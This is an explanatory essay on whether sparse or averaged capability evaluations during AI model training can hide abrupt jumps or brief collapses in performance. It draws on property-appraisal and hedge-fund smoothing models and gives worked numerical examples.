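# Do infrequent or averaged capability evaluations hide abrupt jumps in model behaviour?

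## Capability evaluations and what counts as an abrupt jump

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer chemistry questions, write working code, or break into a practice computer network. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations at a few points during training, or once at release, and usually publish an average over many tasks. Training alters a model thousands of times between two tests, so a sudden change in behaviour could occur between them, or be hidden by the average.

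Real estate economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a property index built from occasional appraisals looks steadier than the market it describes. This is only an analogy, but it is useful because the property literature states its assumptions and correction formulas precisely enough to check each one against how people test AI models.

### How developers train and score a model

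A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During pretraining, a program adjusts the weights step by step so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then fits the model to its intended use, with worked examples or rewards for good answers. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which anyone who holds them can test later.

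Pretraining lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) computes the loss for a single token as −log₂ P(w), where P(w) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits. The log-likelihood is the same quantity with the sign reversed, and testers can also compute it for the correct answer to a test question. It changes whenever the model's probability for that answer changes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, can stay the same while the probabilities change, because each answer flips from wrong to right only at a cut-off.

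Loss is a poor guide to particular skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) gave small models different kinds of symbolic warm-up training, then trained them all on about 100 billion tokens of text. Two of the models finished with the same perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), 11.074, but one averaged 87.4% on 17 small language tasks and the other 80.3%. Chang and colleagues also found that the loss on the whole body of text fell smoothly during training while the loss on individual examples rose and dropped suddenly.

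Training runs that differ only in their random seed may learn different things, or learn the same thing at different times. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.

The evaluation interval, the distance between two successive tests, varies widely. Pythia, a family of open research models, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report of an open model for mathematics and search, covers 54 checkpoints between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens, an average of one test per 78 billion tokens. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes tests of a 30-billion-parameter model by stage of pretraining, with some extra checkpoints two-thirds of the way through a stage.

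### Training progress, model size and calendar time

A "sudden gain in capability" can mean a jump on a graph whose horizontal axis is training progress, model size or calendar time. When the axis is training progress, each point is a checkpoint of one network from a single run. When it is model size, each point is a different network, usually one that has finished training. When it is calendar time, each point is a model release, regardless of which company made the model or how.

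Training progress is the only axis that follows a single model as it changes, whereas a plot against model size compares separately trained networks. Researchers usually use the term "emergent ability" for differences across model size. It means an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

A capability can appear abruptly during training even when finished models of different sizes perform equally well. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes on a task of continuing a repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million parameters solved it by the end of training, as did all ten with 410 million, so comparing the finished models at those two sizes would show no change. During training,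 however, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a time that differed from seed to seed. Model size did affect the timing, with larger models learning the task earlier on average.

Conversely, a jump in score between two model sizes doesn't show how quickly either model learned the task, because the two were trained separately. Plots of score against size usually show one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from hundreds of random seeds on simple counting and addition tasks. With the same data and settings throughout, they could pick out some seeds whose scores rose steadily with size and others whose scores jumped.

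Two models trained on the same amount of text can score differently if one comes from a finished run and the other from partway through a longer one. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained to completion on 40 billion tokens with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion. After identical further training, the completed model solved 17.96% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within sixteen attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.38%. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers shrink it towards the end of a run, and the checkpoint was taken before that happened. A curve through checkpoints can therefore differ from a curve through finished runs by a factor of almost two at the same token count.

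Jumps over training time may also have different causes from jumps across data or model size. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, traces sudden learning over training time to the S-shaped growth of each skill. For data and model size, it gives a different condition, which is that the training set must contain an example of the skill and the network must have room for it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, likewise calls prediction across model sizes "orthogonal" to prediction within a run.

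The public usually sees progress plotted against calendar time, which is the hardest axis to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one index and finds that the record score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Thirteen models set the record between then and June 2026, 16 to 104 days apart, and the line has no data between those dates. A release can also combine several changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a jump between releases may have little to do with pretraining.

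Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some earlier public tests had used an internal checkpoint of the same model, which scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model therefore had at least two levels of ability during its development, and a chart with one point per release cannot show whether the rise between them was sudden or slow. Pooling public data does not solve this problem. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed released trajectories and found that size, training recipe, checkpoint structure and evaluation all varied together across the four series it had, so it could not isolate a cause.

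### Jumps, steep rises, transients and noise

A model's capability path is the line we would get by testing it at every training step, and it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A jump is a large change in that path, up or down, over a stretch of training *w* that is much shorter than the interval *h* between evaluations. Whether a change counts as a jump therefore depends on the testing schedule. A rise that takes 5 billion tokens is a jump if evaluations are 100 billion tokens apart, but a gradual change if they are 500 million apart.

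This differs from how technology forecasters use the related term "discontinuity". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what one would expect from past progress, and measures its size in years of earlier progress. That definition depends on surprise, but a jump can occur even when the reported scores are unsurprising.

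In an invented example, a developer trains one model on 300 billion tokens, and a tester gives it a 1,000-question test every 10 billion tokens. A second tester checks the model only at 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens (in bold).

| Tokens so far (billions) | Score at each test, in % correct |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 20, 21, 19, 20, 22, 20, 19, 21, 20, **20** |
| 110 to 200 | 21, 20, 24, 30, 36, 41, 47, 51, 49, **50** |
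| 210 to 300 | 49, 51, 18, 50, 51, 49, 80, 79, 81, **80** |

The second tester reports 20, 50 and 80, which form a straight line. The first 30-point gain was steep but gradual. It passed through a series of intermediate scores over about 60 billion tokens, more than half of the second tester's interval. The next 30 points arrived between 260 and 270 billion tokens, at most a tenth of that interval, so this gain was a jump by the second tester's standard. It is unclear whether it was also a jump by the first tester's standard, because the climb might have taken the whole 10 billion tokens or only a few steps.

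At 230 billion tokens the score fell to 18 and then recovered. For the second tester this was a transient, a change that reverses before the next scheduled test. Later tests can still detect the gain from a jump, but they can't detect a transient.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a real open model, OLMo3-32B. Checkpoints were given easy sums after worked examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, which can lead a model to continue the sequence with 4 instead of doing the sum. The model scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. These tests were 20 billion tokens apart, about a quarter of the average spacing in *ZGCM-1*.

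Noise is the variation in scores that would appear even if capability stayed constant. In the invented series, noise alone moves the first twelve scores between 19 and 22. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share correct and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, that gives 1.3 percentage points at a score of 20% and 1.6 at 50%. Differences of one or two points therefore don't indicate a change in capability, while the fall from 51 to 18 is about 16 times the standard error of a difference between two such scores.

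Researchers differ on how to separate noise from real change. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define noise as the standard deviation of a benchmark score over the last checkpoints of a run, divided by the mean score. For models with a billion parameters, they found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, varied over a range of 1.7% within the final 30 checkpoints. But the weights differ between checkpoints, so this variation combines measurement error with real changes in the model. The distinction matters when scores are averaged to remove noise, because averaging can also hide real changes. *ZGCM-1* reports five-checkpoint averages on three of its benchmarks, where it attributes the variation between neighbouring points to sampling noise as much as to capability. In the invented series, the same averaging would raise the score at 230 billion tokens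 from 18 to 43.8, making a 33-point loss look like a mild dip.

To check that the collapse they reported was not noise, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which avoids artifacts from grading free text, and averaged over four seeds. They also ran common benchmarks across pretraining, and those scores held steady. This is good evidence that the change was real, but the prompts were designed as traps, and a model that fails them at one checkpoint may still be able to do arithmetic.

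Rules that guard against noise can also miss brief changes. Howe counts a capability as acquired only when the score passes a fixed threshold at two consecutive tests. Howe had earlier set the threshold at half of each run's own maximum, but a single outlier late in one run distorted that threshold. A two-test rule would accept the jump to 80 in the invented series. If applied to losses, it would reject the collapse at 230 billion tokens, which lasted for one test.

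### Four claims in one question

Whether infrequent or averaged evaluations hide abrupt jumps is really several questions, and the answers need not agree.

The claim that infrequent tests hide jumps can mean that they miss a jump's timing and speed, or that they miss the jump altogether. The tester with three dates detects the last gain but not when or how fast it came, and misses the collapse at 230 billion tokens completely. How much this matters depends on how common such temporary changes are and how long they last.

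Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints or over tasks also hides jumps. Suppose an index gives equal weight to twenty skills. If the score for one skill rises from 49 to 80 and the other nineteen don't change, the index rises by about 1.5 points.

The choice of metric may also create apparent jumps or hide real ones. An all-or-nothing score can make a slow improvement look sudden, which is the central issue in the dispute over emergent abilities. If every apparent jump came from the metric, infrequent testing would have no jumps to hide. A benchmark near its ceiling hides improvement instead, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason why early comparisons made Mythos Preview look no better than GPT-5.5.

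The last claim is that a correction can recover what the reports leave out. Property economists try to do this when they estimate actual market prices from a smoothed index. For the invented model, it would mean inferring a collapse and a jump from the scores 20, 50 and 80. Whether such a method can work depends on whether AI scores partly reflect old information, as appraisals do, or are just measured far apart in time.

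## How appraisals smooth property returns

Shares in a large company trade all day, so anyone can look up the price. An office block may go years without a sale, and because no two buildings are alike, the price of one is only a rough guide to the value of another. Investors still want regular figures, so they pay appraisers (valuers, in Britain) to estimate what each building would sell for, and index compilers combine the estimates.

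Most research on the subject uses two indices. The National Council of Real Estate Investment Fiduciaries (NCREIF) publishes a quarterly index for the United States, and Investment Property Databank (IPD) compiled monthly and annual ones for Britain. The monthly IPD index covered more than 3,500 properties worth £32.5 billion at the end of 2008, according to *Unsmoothing Real Estate Returns* (Lizieri, Satchell and Wongwachara, 2010).

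The return on a property is the percentage change in its value over a period, plus any rent. Investors usually measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of returns. British commercial property looked safer than government bonds between 1971 and 2005, with an annual volatility of 10.3% against 14.5% for bonds. Key and Marcato (2007), in *Index Smoothing and the Volatility of UK Commercial Property*, thought this implausible, since rents and property values have some of the features of shares. A standard portfolio model using the raw figures would have put 61% of an investor's money into property, far more than any institution held. They concluded that the property index was smoothed, meaning each reported return mixed new information with old.

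### Where the smoothing comes from

Much of the smoothing comes from how appraisers weigh evidence. A sale price is a noisy signal of a building's worth because it depends partly on who happened to be buying and what they knew. Quan and Quigley (1991), in *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets*, modelled the appraiser's task as separating signal from noise and showed that smoothing can be the best way to do it.

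Suppose an appraiser's existing estimate of a building's value has a typical error of 5%, and the price of a comparable building sold this month has a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the most accurate blend weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error, which puts 80% on the old estimate and 20% on the new price. If there were four such sales, their average price would get half the weight. An appraiser should therefore give old valuations more weight when few buildings are selling. Sales can fall quickly. Alcock, Lizieri and colleagues noted in *Private Commercial Real Estate Returns and the Valuation Process* (2012) that purchases recorded by IPD in 2008 were 80% below their 2006 level.

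This blend gives the best estimate of what the building is worth today, but a series of such estimates is a poor record of how the market moved because every real change shows up late. Quan and Quigley wanted the best single appraisal, while most later researchers wanted the market return behind the series, so the two groups can agree on the mechanism and still disagree about whether it is a fault.

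Anchoring probably adds to the lag. Alcock and colleagues review experiments in which professional valuers started from an earlier figure and adjusted it too little when new evidence came in. In one experiment, the effect shrank or disappeared when experts valued property in areas they knew well. Anchoring should matter most in a monthly index, where the valuer often updates last month's figure without inspecting the property.

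Timing is a separate problem. Under IPD's rules, a month-end figure can be based on a valuation made up to ten working days earlier, as Bond and Hwang (2005) noted in *Smoothing, Nonsynchronous Appraisal and Cross-Sectional Aggregation in Real Estate Price Indices*. The information used in the valuation may be even older, because an appraiser may ignore small daily movements in interest rates. An index built from such figures combines values from different days. Key and Marcato add that if some valuers react to news faster than others, a change in prices will reach the index over several periods, which could smooth the index even if no single valuation were smoothed.

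Irregular appraisal dates make a single building's reported returns less smooth. In Bond and Hwang's model, one reported "month" might cover 40 days of growth and the next only 20, so the reported returns vary more than the true ones and a high return tends to precede a low one. The effect is usually small, and becomes large only when the average return is high relative to volatility and the appraisal dates are very erratic.

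Indices can also contain stale appraisals, which are old valuations carried forward until they are replaced. A quarterly index might have each building appraised once a year, with a quarter of the buildings appraised each quarter. If all the buildings gain 20% overnight, the index rises by about 5 points in each of the next four quarters, even if every appraisal is accurate on the day it is made. Bond and Hwang suspected that many property valuations in the monthly British index were slow to reflect new information.

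### Geltner's rule

Most attempts to model all this start from a formula that Key and Marcato trace to Blundell and Ward in 1987. The current valuation is a weighted average of the market price and the last valuation:

Vₜ = (1 − α)Pₜ + αVₜ₋₁

Here V is the valuation, P the market price and α the smoothing weight, between 0 and 1. Subtracting the same equation for the previous period turns values into changes. If the values are in logarithms, those changes are returns, and the result is the rule that David Geltner, an American real estate economist, made standard:

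Rₜ = αRₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)rₜ

The reported return R is α times the previous reported return plus (1 − α) times the true return r. At α = 0, the index follows the market exactly. At α = 0.6, a single 20-point jump in the market appears as a gradual rise of 8 points in the first period, 4.8 in the second, 2.9 in the third and 1.7 in the fourth. The reported rises eventually add up to 20 points, and the index reflects about 92% of the jump after five periods.

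The rule also gives the loss of volatility. Assume that true returns are uncorrelated with one another and have variance σ². The last reported return contains only earlier true returns, so it is uncorrelated with the current one, and the variances of the two terms simply add:

Var(R) = α²Var(R) + (1 − α)²σ²

Moving the first term to the left and dividing by 1 − α² gives

Var(R) = (1 − α)²σ² / (1 − α²) = σ²(1 − α)/(1 + α)

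With α = 0.6 the ratio is 0.4/1.6, or one quarter. Volatility is the square root of variance, so the index has half the true volatility. Smoothing doesn't change the average return, because the weights α and 1 − α add up to one.

Smoothing also makes returns predictable. Under the rule, neighbouring reported returns have a correlation of α, and returns n periods apart have a correlation of αⁿ. This serial correlation is the main statistical sign of smoothing, because past returns shouldn't predict future ones in an efficient market.

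Alcock and colleagues found that the monthly IPD index had autocorrelations of 0.903 at a lag of one month, 0.760 at three, 0.511 at six and 0.176 at twelve. If α were 0.903, the rule would predict 0.74, 0.54 and 0.29 for the last three. The rule fits well up to six months, but by twelve months the measured correlation has fallen further than predicted.

A temporary change can also affect the index after it has ended. If the market rises by 20 points and falls back in the next period, the index is 8 points up after the first period, 4.8 after the second and 2.9 after the third, although the market returned to its starting level in the second. But the formula uses only the market price on each valuation date, so a rise and fall that both happen between two dates have no effect on the index, whatever the value of α.

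### Weighted averages of past returns

Geltner's rule spreads each change over all later periods in a fixed pattern. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003) allowed other patterns in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*. Hedge funds often hold assets that seldom trade, and their managers must value these assets every month. Some managers extrapolate in a straight line from the last known price. Others average quotes from several brokers, who may themselves be extrapolating, and a few deliberately underreport a good month's gain to offset a later loss.

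In the model, the reported return is a weighted average of the current true return and the k before it:

Rₜ = θ₀rₜ + θ₁rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖrₜ₋ₖ

The weights θ each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so reported returns fully reflect any news within k periods. The mean return is unchanged. If true returns are independent, the variance of reported returns is the true variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, θ₀² + θ₁² + … + θₖ². This sum is 1 when all the weight falls on the current return and smallest when the weights are equal. Geltner's rule is the case with infinitely many weights, 1 − α, (1 − α)α, (1 − α)α² and so on. Their squares sum to (1 − α)/(1 + α), the ratio derived above.

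Suppose a fund's reported return is the equally weighted average of its true returns for the current month and the two before it. The squared weights add up to one third, so reported volatility falls to the square root of that, or 58% of its true level. Neighbouring reported returns share two of their three months, which gives them a correlation of 67%. The Sharpe ratio, which in this model is the average return divided by volatility, rises by 73%, a factor of √3. The fund therefore looks much better for its level of risk, even though its investors' average return is unchanged.

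This kind of smoothing is hard to detect from a fund's long-run record. Getmansky and colleagues showed that the gap between cumulative reported and cumulative true returns doesn't keep growing. In the three-month case, the gap's variance is only slightly larger than that of one month's true return, however long the fund has been running. *A Dynamic Model of Private Asset Allocation* (2025) concludes that correcting for smoothing in private equity, which managers also value by estimate, may make little difference to long-term investors, because short-term smoothing barely affects returns over long periods.

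Serial correlation can have other causes, and Getmansky and colleagues checked several before settling on smoothing. In their simulations, for example, managers' performance fees produced correlations of no more than 4.4%, and in the wrong direction. They judged assets with no ready market price to be the most likely explanation for the serial correlation in their 908 funds.

### Averages over time

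Averaging can smooth a series even when every observation in it is correct and up to date. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain* (Working, 1960) shows this for a random walk, a series in which each change is independent of the ones before. Daily exchange rates roughly follow a random walk. Changes between month-end values of a random walk have no serial correlation, but changes between monthly averages do.

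A small shock that arrives a fraction s of the way through January raises the price for the remaining 1 − s of the month, so it adds 1 − s of its size to January's average and all of its size to February's. The difference between the two averages therefore contains a share s of the shock. By the same reasoning, a shock that arrives a fraction s of the way through February contributes a share 1 − s.

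The variance of the difference depends on the squares of the shares s and 1 − s. With a steady stream of shocks, each square averages one third over a month, so the variance is two thirds of that of a change between two month-end prices. The next difference, from February to March, contains February's shocks again, this time with share s. The product s(1 − s) averages one sixth, and dividing that by two thirds gives a serial correlation of one quarter. If each monthly average used only two readings, the variance would be 75% of that of a month-end change and the correlation would be one sixth.

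| Reporting rule | Reported returns after a one-off rise of 20 points | Reported variance as a share of true variance | Correlation of neighbouring returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value on a fixed date | 20, then 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Geltner's rule with α = 0.6 | 8, 4.8, 2.9, 1.7 and so on | 25% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights over three periods | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 33% | 0.67 |
| Average over each whole period | 10, 10 if the rise comes mid-period | 67% | 0.25 |

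Researchers have repeatedly missed this. A comment on *Temporal Aggregation and Structural Inference in Macroeconomics* (1987) warned that an economist who tests monthly averages of an exchange rate may wrongly conclude that the rate isn't a random walk. *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation* (Crawley, 2019) found that recent studies of household income and spending had overlooked the same point. Ahmad and Paya (2020) worked out exact formulas for averaged and for periodically sampled random walks, and found that real exchange rates fit them.

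Smoothing caused by averaging is simple to remedy if the original readings still exist. A guide hosted by San José State University advises using the value at one fixed point in each interval, such as the end, instead of the average. Long gaps between observations don't smooth a random walk, because the changes between those values keep their full variance however far apart the points are. Smoothing requires mixing earlier values into later ones. In AI evaluation, the five-checkpoint averages in *ZGCM-1* do this, while a test of a single checkpoint is closer to a month-end price.

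### How large the smoothing is

Nobody can observe α directly, and estimates of it vary widely. Key and Marcato, writing for the Investment Property Forum, a British industry body, found that academics had recommended multiplying the volatility of the annual IPD index by factors from 1.5 to 3.5. Their own tests of five correction methods, over several historical periods, gave volatility estimates ranging from below the index's to almost three times as high.

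Their central estimate of annual volatility was 13% to 15%, or 1.3 to 1.5 times the index figure. By Geltner's formula, that corresponds to an α between about 0.26 and 0.38. Two outside checks gave similar results. An early index based on actual sales suggested 12.5%, and property company share prices, after an allowance for debt, suggested 15%. Eleven firms that made their own estimates averaged 13.8%, but most of them used the same simple method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

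Bond and Hwang argued that the usual method overstates smoothing because it estimates α from the index as if the index were a single building. Appraisers differ, and the slowest keep moving the index long after the others have caught up. For example, if an index combines two buildings of equal value, one with α = 0.2 and the other with α = 0.9, it is still rising by 0.35 points per period ten periods after a 20-point jump. A single building with the average α of 0.55 would be rising by only 0.02 points. Someone who looked at this late rise in the index would conclude that appraisers in general were very slow.

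Allowing for this and for timing errors, Bond and Hwang estimated average smoothing at 0.572 for the quarterly American index and 0.856 for the monthly British one. True volatility would then be 1.70 and 3.37 times the reported figure, compared with 2.27 and 4.24 by the usual method. After this correction, property share prices were still about 50% more volatile than the appraised properties. They attributed the difference to noise in the stock market, which would make share prices a poor measure of buildings' true volatility.

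The multiplier of 3.37 is for monthly returns and the Forum's 1.3 to 1.5 is for annual returns, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. Under Geltner's rule, returns added up over n periods keep a share 1 − 2α(1 − αⁿ)/(n(1 − α²)) of their true variance. With a monthly α of 0.856 and n = 12, that share is 55%, which implies a multiplier of 1.35 for annual returns. An appraiser who adjusts very slowly each month may still have caught up with most of the news by the end of the year. The difference between monthly and annual returns can't explain the whole academic range, since the multipliers of 1.5 to 3.5 were already for annual figures.

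Bond, Hwang and Marcato (2006), in *An Analysis of Commercial Real Estate Returns*, examined 2,394 individual British properties and found an average α of only 0.14, or 0.425 after allowing for timing errors, compared with 0.89 for the index built from such properties. They considered three explanations for this gap, the "smoothing puzzle". Short histories bias the estimates for single properties downwards, and the median α was 0.83 among properties with more than 150 months of data. Combining properties raised α by 0.1 to 0.15 in some simulations. The whole property market may also move slowly, in which case part of the index's serial correlation is real.

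Every estimate in this literature depends on an assumption about true returns, because index figures alone can't show how much of the serial correlation comes from the market and how much from the appraisers. If true returns are themselves correlated, an analyst who attributes all the correlation to appraisers will overestimate the smoothing, and the correction will add volatility that the market never had.

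Some economists doubt that appraisals generally smooth returns. Bond and colleagues cite Lai and Wang's 1998 paper, *Appraisal Smoothing: The Other Side of the Story*, which raised a number of objections to the existing research. In Bond and Hwang's model, appraisals don't always reduce volatility. For the range of α that an earlier study found among thirty British properties, true volatility could be from 0.85 to 5.77 times the reported monthly figure. At 0.85, reported volatility is higher than true volatility because timing errors add more variation than slow updating removes.

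Smoothing also seems to change over time. *The Dynamics of Appraisal Smoothing* found little evidence of it in the American index from 1978 to the mid-1990s, then a significant increase up to the end of 2010. Average smoothing over the whole period was close to zero, well below Bond and Hwang's figure of 0.572 for the same index. Smoothing rose with property prices and with uncertainty, and fell during recessions.

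Alcock and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Britain, where smoothing was strongest when share prices were falling sharply and property was doing badly. Quan and Quigley's argument implies this, since sales are scarce in a slump. But British valuers seem to have marked values down faster in 2007 and 2008 than in the downturn of 1990, and to have drawn more on evidence from outside the property market. The two studies differ in country, model and measure of market conditions, so they may not contradict each other. If either is right, a single α estimated over decades will be too high in some years and too low in others, and the error may be largest in a crash, when investors most need to know how fast prices are moving.

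## What infrequent evaluation hides and what it does not

An appraiser starts from an old valuation and moves only part of the way towards the latest evidence. A tester loads a checkpoint, gives it a set of questions and marks the answers. The score depends on the weights, the questions and some chance in how the model generates answers, but not on any earlier score, so α in Geltner's rule is zero.

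*ZGCM-1* describes tests of this kind. Its developers ran each of 54 saved checkpoints directly, with no further training, and kept the questions and settings fixed. The result at 2.5 trillion tokens was measured independently of the result at 2.4 trillion. The first premise of the analogy therefore fails in the ordinary case, because infrequent testing does not smooth the results, however long the gaps between tests.

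A limited search found no published work that applies appraisal smoothing to AI evaluation, so the comparison has to be worked out from the formulas. The nearest match, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), smooths accuracy estimates for phi-4, a Microsoft model, across 34 task types rather than over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies price-index methods to AI services, which is a different use of economics.

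### Long gaps leave the variance intact

Suppose a model's score follows a random walk in which each training step adds an independent change with variance σ². Variances of independent changes add, so the change between two tests m steps apart has variance mσ², and dividing by m recovers σ². If the standard deviation is 1 point per step and tests are 100 steps apart, the reported changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the model's actual changes over 100 steps. An appraiser with α = 0.6 would have reported a quarter of the true variance.

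So infrequent testing preserves variance, the quantity that property economists most wanted to recover. But a tester can learn little about jumps from variance. For example, one model's score might move 1 point up or down at every step, while another's usually stays still but has a 1% chance at each step of moving 10 points up or down. Both have a one-step variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 points over 100 steps, so a tester who measured only their volatility, even perfectly, could not tell which one jumps.

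The result also depends on the changes being independent. If a score fluctuates around a fixed level, with an independent deviation of variance v at each step, the difference between any two tests has variance 2v, whether they are one step apart or 25. A tester who assumed a random walk and divided the 25-step variance by 25 would underestimate the one-step variance by a factor of 25, even though every reported score was accurate. Some real scores do reverse, as when OLMo3-32B lost its ability to do sums after misleading examples and then regained it.

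### Timing, speed, extremes and reversals

Infrequent evaluation most obviously hides when a jump happened. If tests are 0.5 trillion tokens apart and a jump falls between two of them, the best guess is the midpoint, which can be wrong by up to 0.25 trillion tokens and is wrong by 0.125 trillion on average.

The jump also looks slower than it was. Suppose a score rises by 60 points within 0.02 trillion tokens, a rate of at least 3,000 points per trillion. A developer who tests every 0.5 trillion tokens sees 60 points over the interval, or 120 points per trillion, which is 25 times slower. In general, the apparent speed is too low by a factor of h/w, where h is the evaluation interval and w is the width of the rise. There is a 4% chance that a test lands during the rise and splits it into two smaller gains, which would make it look even more gradual.

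Published studies use intervals long enough to make an abrupt change look gradual. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps over the first 36,000 steps of training. For OLMo-3 7B, it used 20 checkpoints about 74,000 steps apart, spanning about 1.4 million steps. For one measure, it used only five checkpoints, about 353,000 steps apart. A change that took 1,000 steps would look about 74 times slower with 20 checkpoints and about 353 times slower with five.

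Tests at long intervals also miss the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a model's score follows a random walk of many small steps, and the change between tests has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score between two tests is on average 8 points above the first test score, but the better of the two test scores is on average only 4 points above it. A developer using the tests to estimate a model's peak capability during training would therefore tend to underestimate it, even though the variance of the reported changes is correct.

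Infrequent evaluation can completely miss a drop in performance that later reverses. OLMo3-32B collapsed and recovered between two good results 0.04 trillion tokens apart, so the dip lasted at most 0.04 trillion tokens. If the test schedule is unrelated to when dips occur, the chance that a test lands in one is the dip's length divided by the interval between tests. Testing every 0.5 trillion tokens would therefore have at most an 8% chance (0.04/0.5) of catching a dip like this. In a run with ten separate dips of 0.04 trillion tokens each, the chance of catching at least one would be 57%, but a single bad score among many good ones is easy to dismiss as a fluke.

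The chance of catching a dip can vary widely within one run. In *ZGCM-1*, the earliest five checkpoints are about 7.5 billion tokens apart, but the spacing grows to about 63 billion near the first trillion tokens and 125 billion near 2.5 trillion. A dip 40 billion tokens wide would span several of the earliest checkpoints, but near 2.5 trillion tokens there would be only a 32% chance of a checkpoint falling within it.

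*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a dip in one model's score at a single test. The researchers briefly trained models on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, before ordinary pretraining, a method called pre-pretraining. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a faulty one, one of their models, with 3 billion parameters, scored 79.2% at 21 billion tokens, 72.2% at 42 billion and 80.7% at 63 billion. Without the middle test, the record would have shown a small, steady improvement.

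In another of their runs, a warmed-up model of the same size, trained on a different body of text, scored 79.5% at 84 billion tokens but 64.4% at the end of training, at 100 billion. No later checkpoint exists, so nobody can tell whether the drop was lasting or temporary. Anyone who tested only the finished model would have reported 64.4% and had no reason to think it unusual.

### Where old results do enter AI evaluation

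Combining scores from several checkpoints causes carry-over. If a model scores 81, 81, 0, 81 and 81 on five successive tests, the average is 64.8, which makes a total collapse look like a moderate decline. If the scores before and after these are also 81, a moving average over the latest five tests would be 64.8 at five successive dates, although the model failed at only one.

The same average shrinks temporary jumps but eventually shows a lasting jump in full. If the score goes from 20 to 80 between two tests and stays there, the reported figures are 32, 44, 56, 68 and 80, so the 60-point rise is spread over five equal steps. This is the equal-weights rule from the hedge fund model, with five periods instead of three. If the score follows a random walk, averaging cuts the variance of reported changes to a fifth of that of the actual changes and gives neighbouring reported changes a correlation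 of 0.8.

*ZGCM-1* plots five-point moving averages of its benchmark scores and tabulates averages over four windows of five checkpoints each. Late in the run, five tests cover about half a trillion tokens, so a jump would take around 0.6 trillion tokens to appear in full in the moving average. If each average is centred on the middle test of the five, the average starts to rise two tests before the jump. The plots also show the individual scores as lighter lines, where a reader can look for jumps, but the table omits them.

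Another common method, the exponential moving average, uses the same formula as the appraiser, with the new score in place of the market price and the last plotted value in place of the last valuation. With α = 0.8, the collapse from 81 to 0 appears as a drop to 64.8. The plotted line then climbs slowly through 68.0, 70.6 and 72.7, although the model had recovered by the next test. But the analyst chose this α and normally still has the raw scores, whereas a property economist has to estimate α and may never see an unsmoothed valuation.

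Averaging scores over several checkpoints can make comparisons between models more reliable. Heineman and colleagues studied how often small models rank two training datasets in the same order as larger models do. On an average of 30 benchmarks, using the mean of the last few checkpoints for both sizes raised the agreement from 68.9% to 71.3%. When they compared partly trained models to predict which would finish ahead, an exponential moving average did better than a single checkpoint at almost every point in training. Averaging suits someone choosing a dataset, who wants to know a model's typical level, but it can hide a brief collapse, so someone looking for abrupt changes should plot the raw scores.

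Carry-over could also come from reusing old results after a model has changed. Suppose a developer updates a model that has taken ten tests, reruns two of them and keeps the old scores for the other eight. If the update improved the model by 20 points on every test, the published average would rise by only 4. If the developer reran none of the tests and reused all the old scores, α would in effect be 1, and the average would not show a change of any size. This example is hypothetical, but it is the closest parallel to appraisal smoothing, because the old scores are used in place of new measurements, like stale appraisals in a property index.

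### Averaging weights makes a different model

"Checkpoint averaging" usually means averaging each weight across several checkpoints, rather than averaging their scores. This produces a new model that developers can test and release, so if it scores 75%, that is a direct measurement of the model. An average of scores, such as 64.8% from four good checkpoints and one failed one, may not match the performance of any model.

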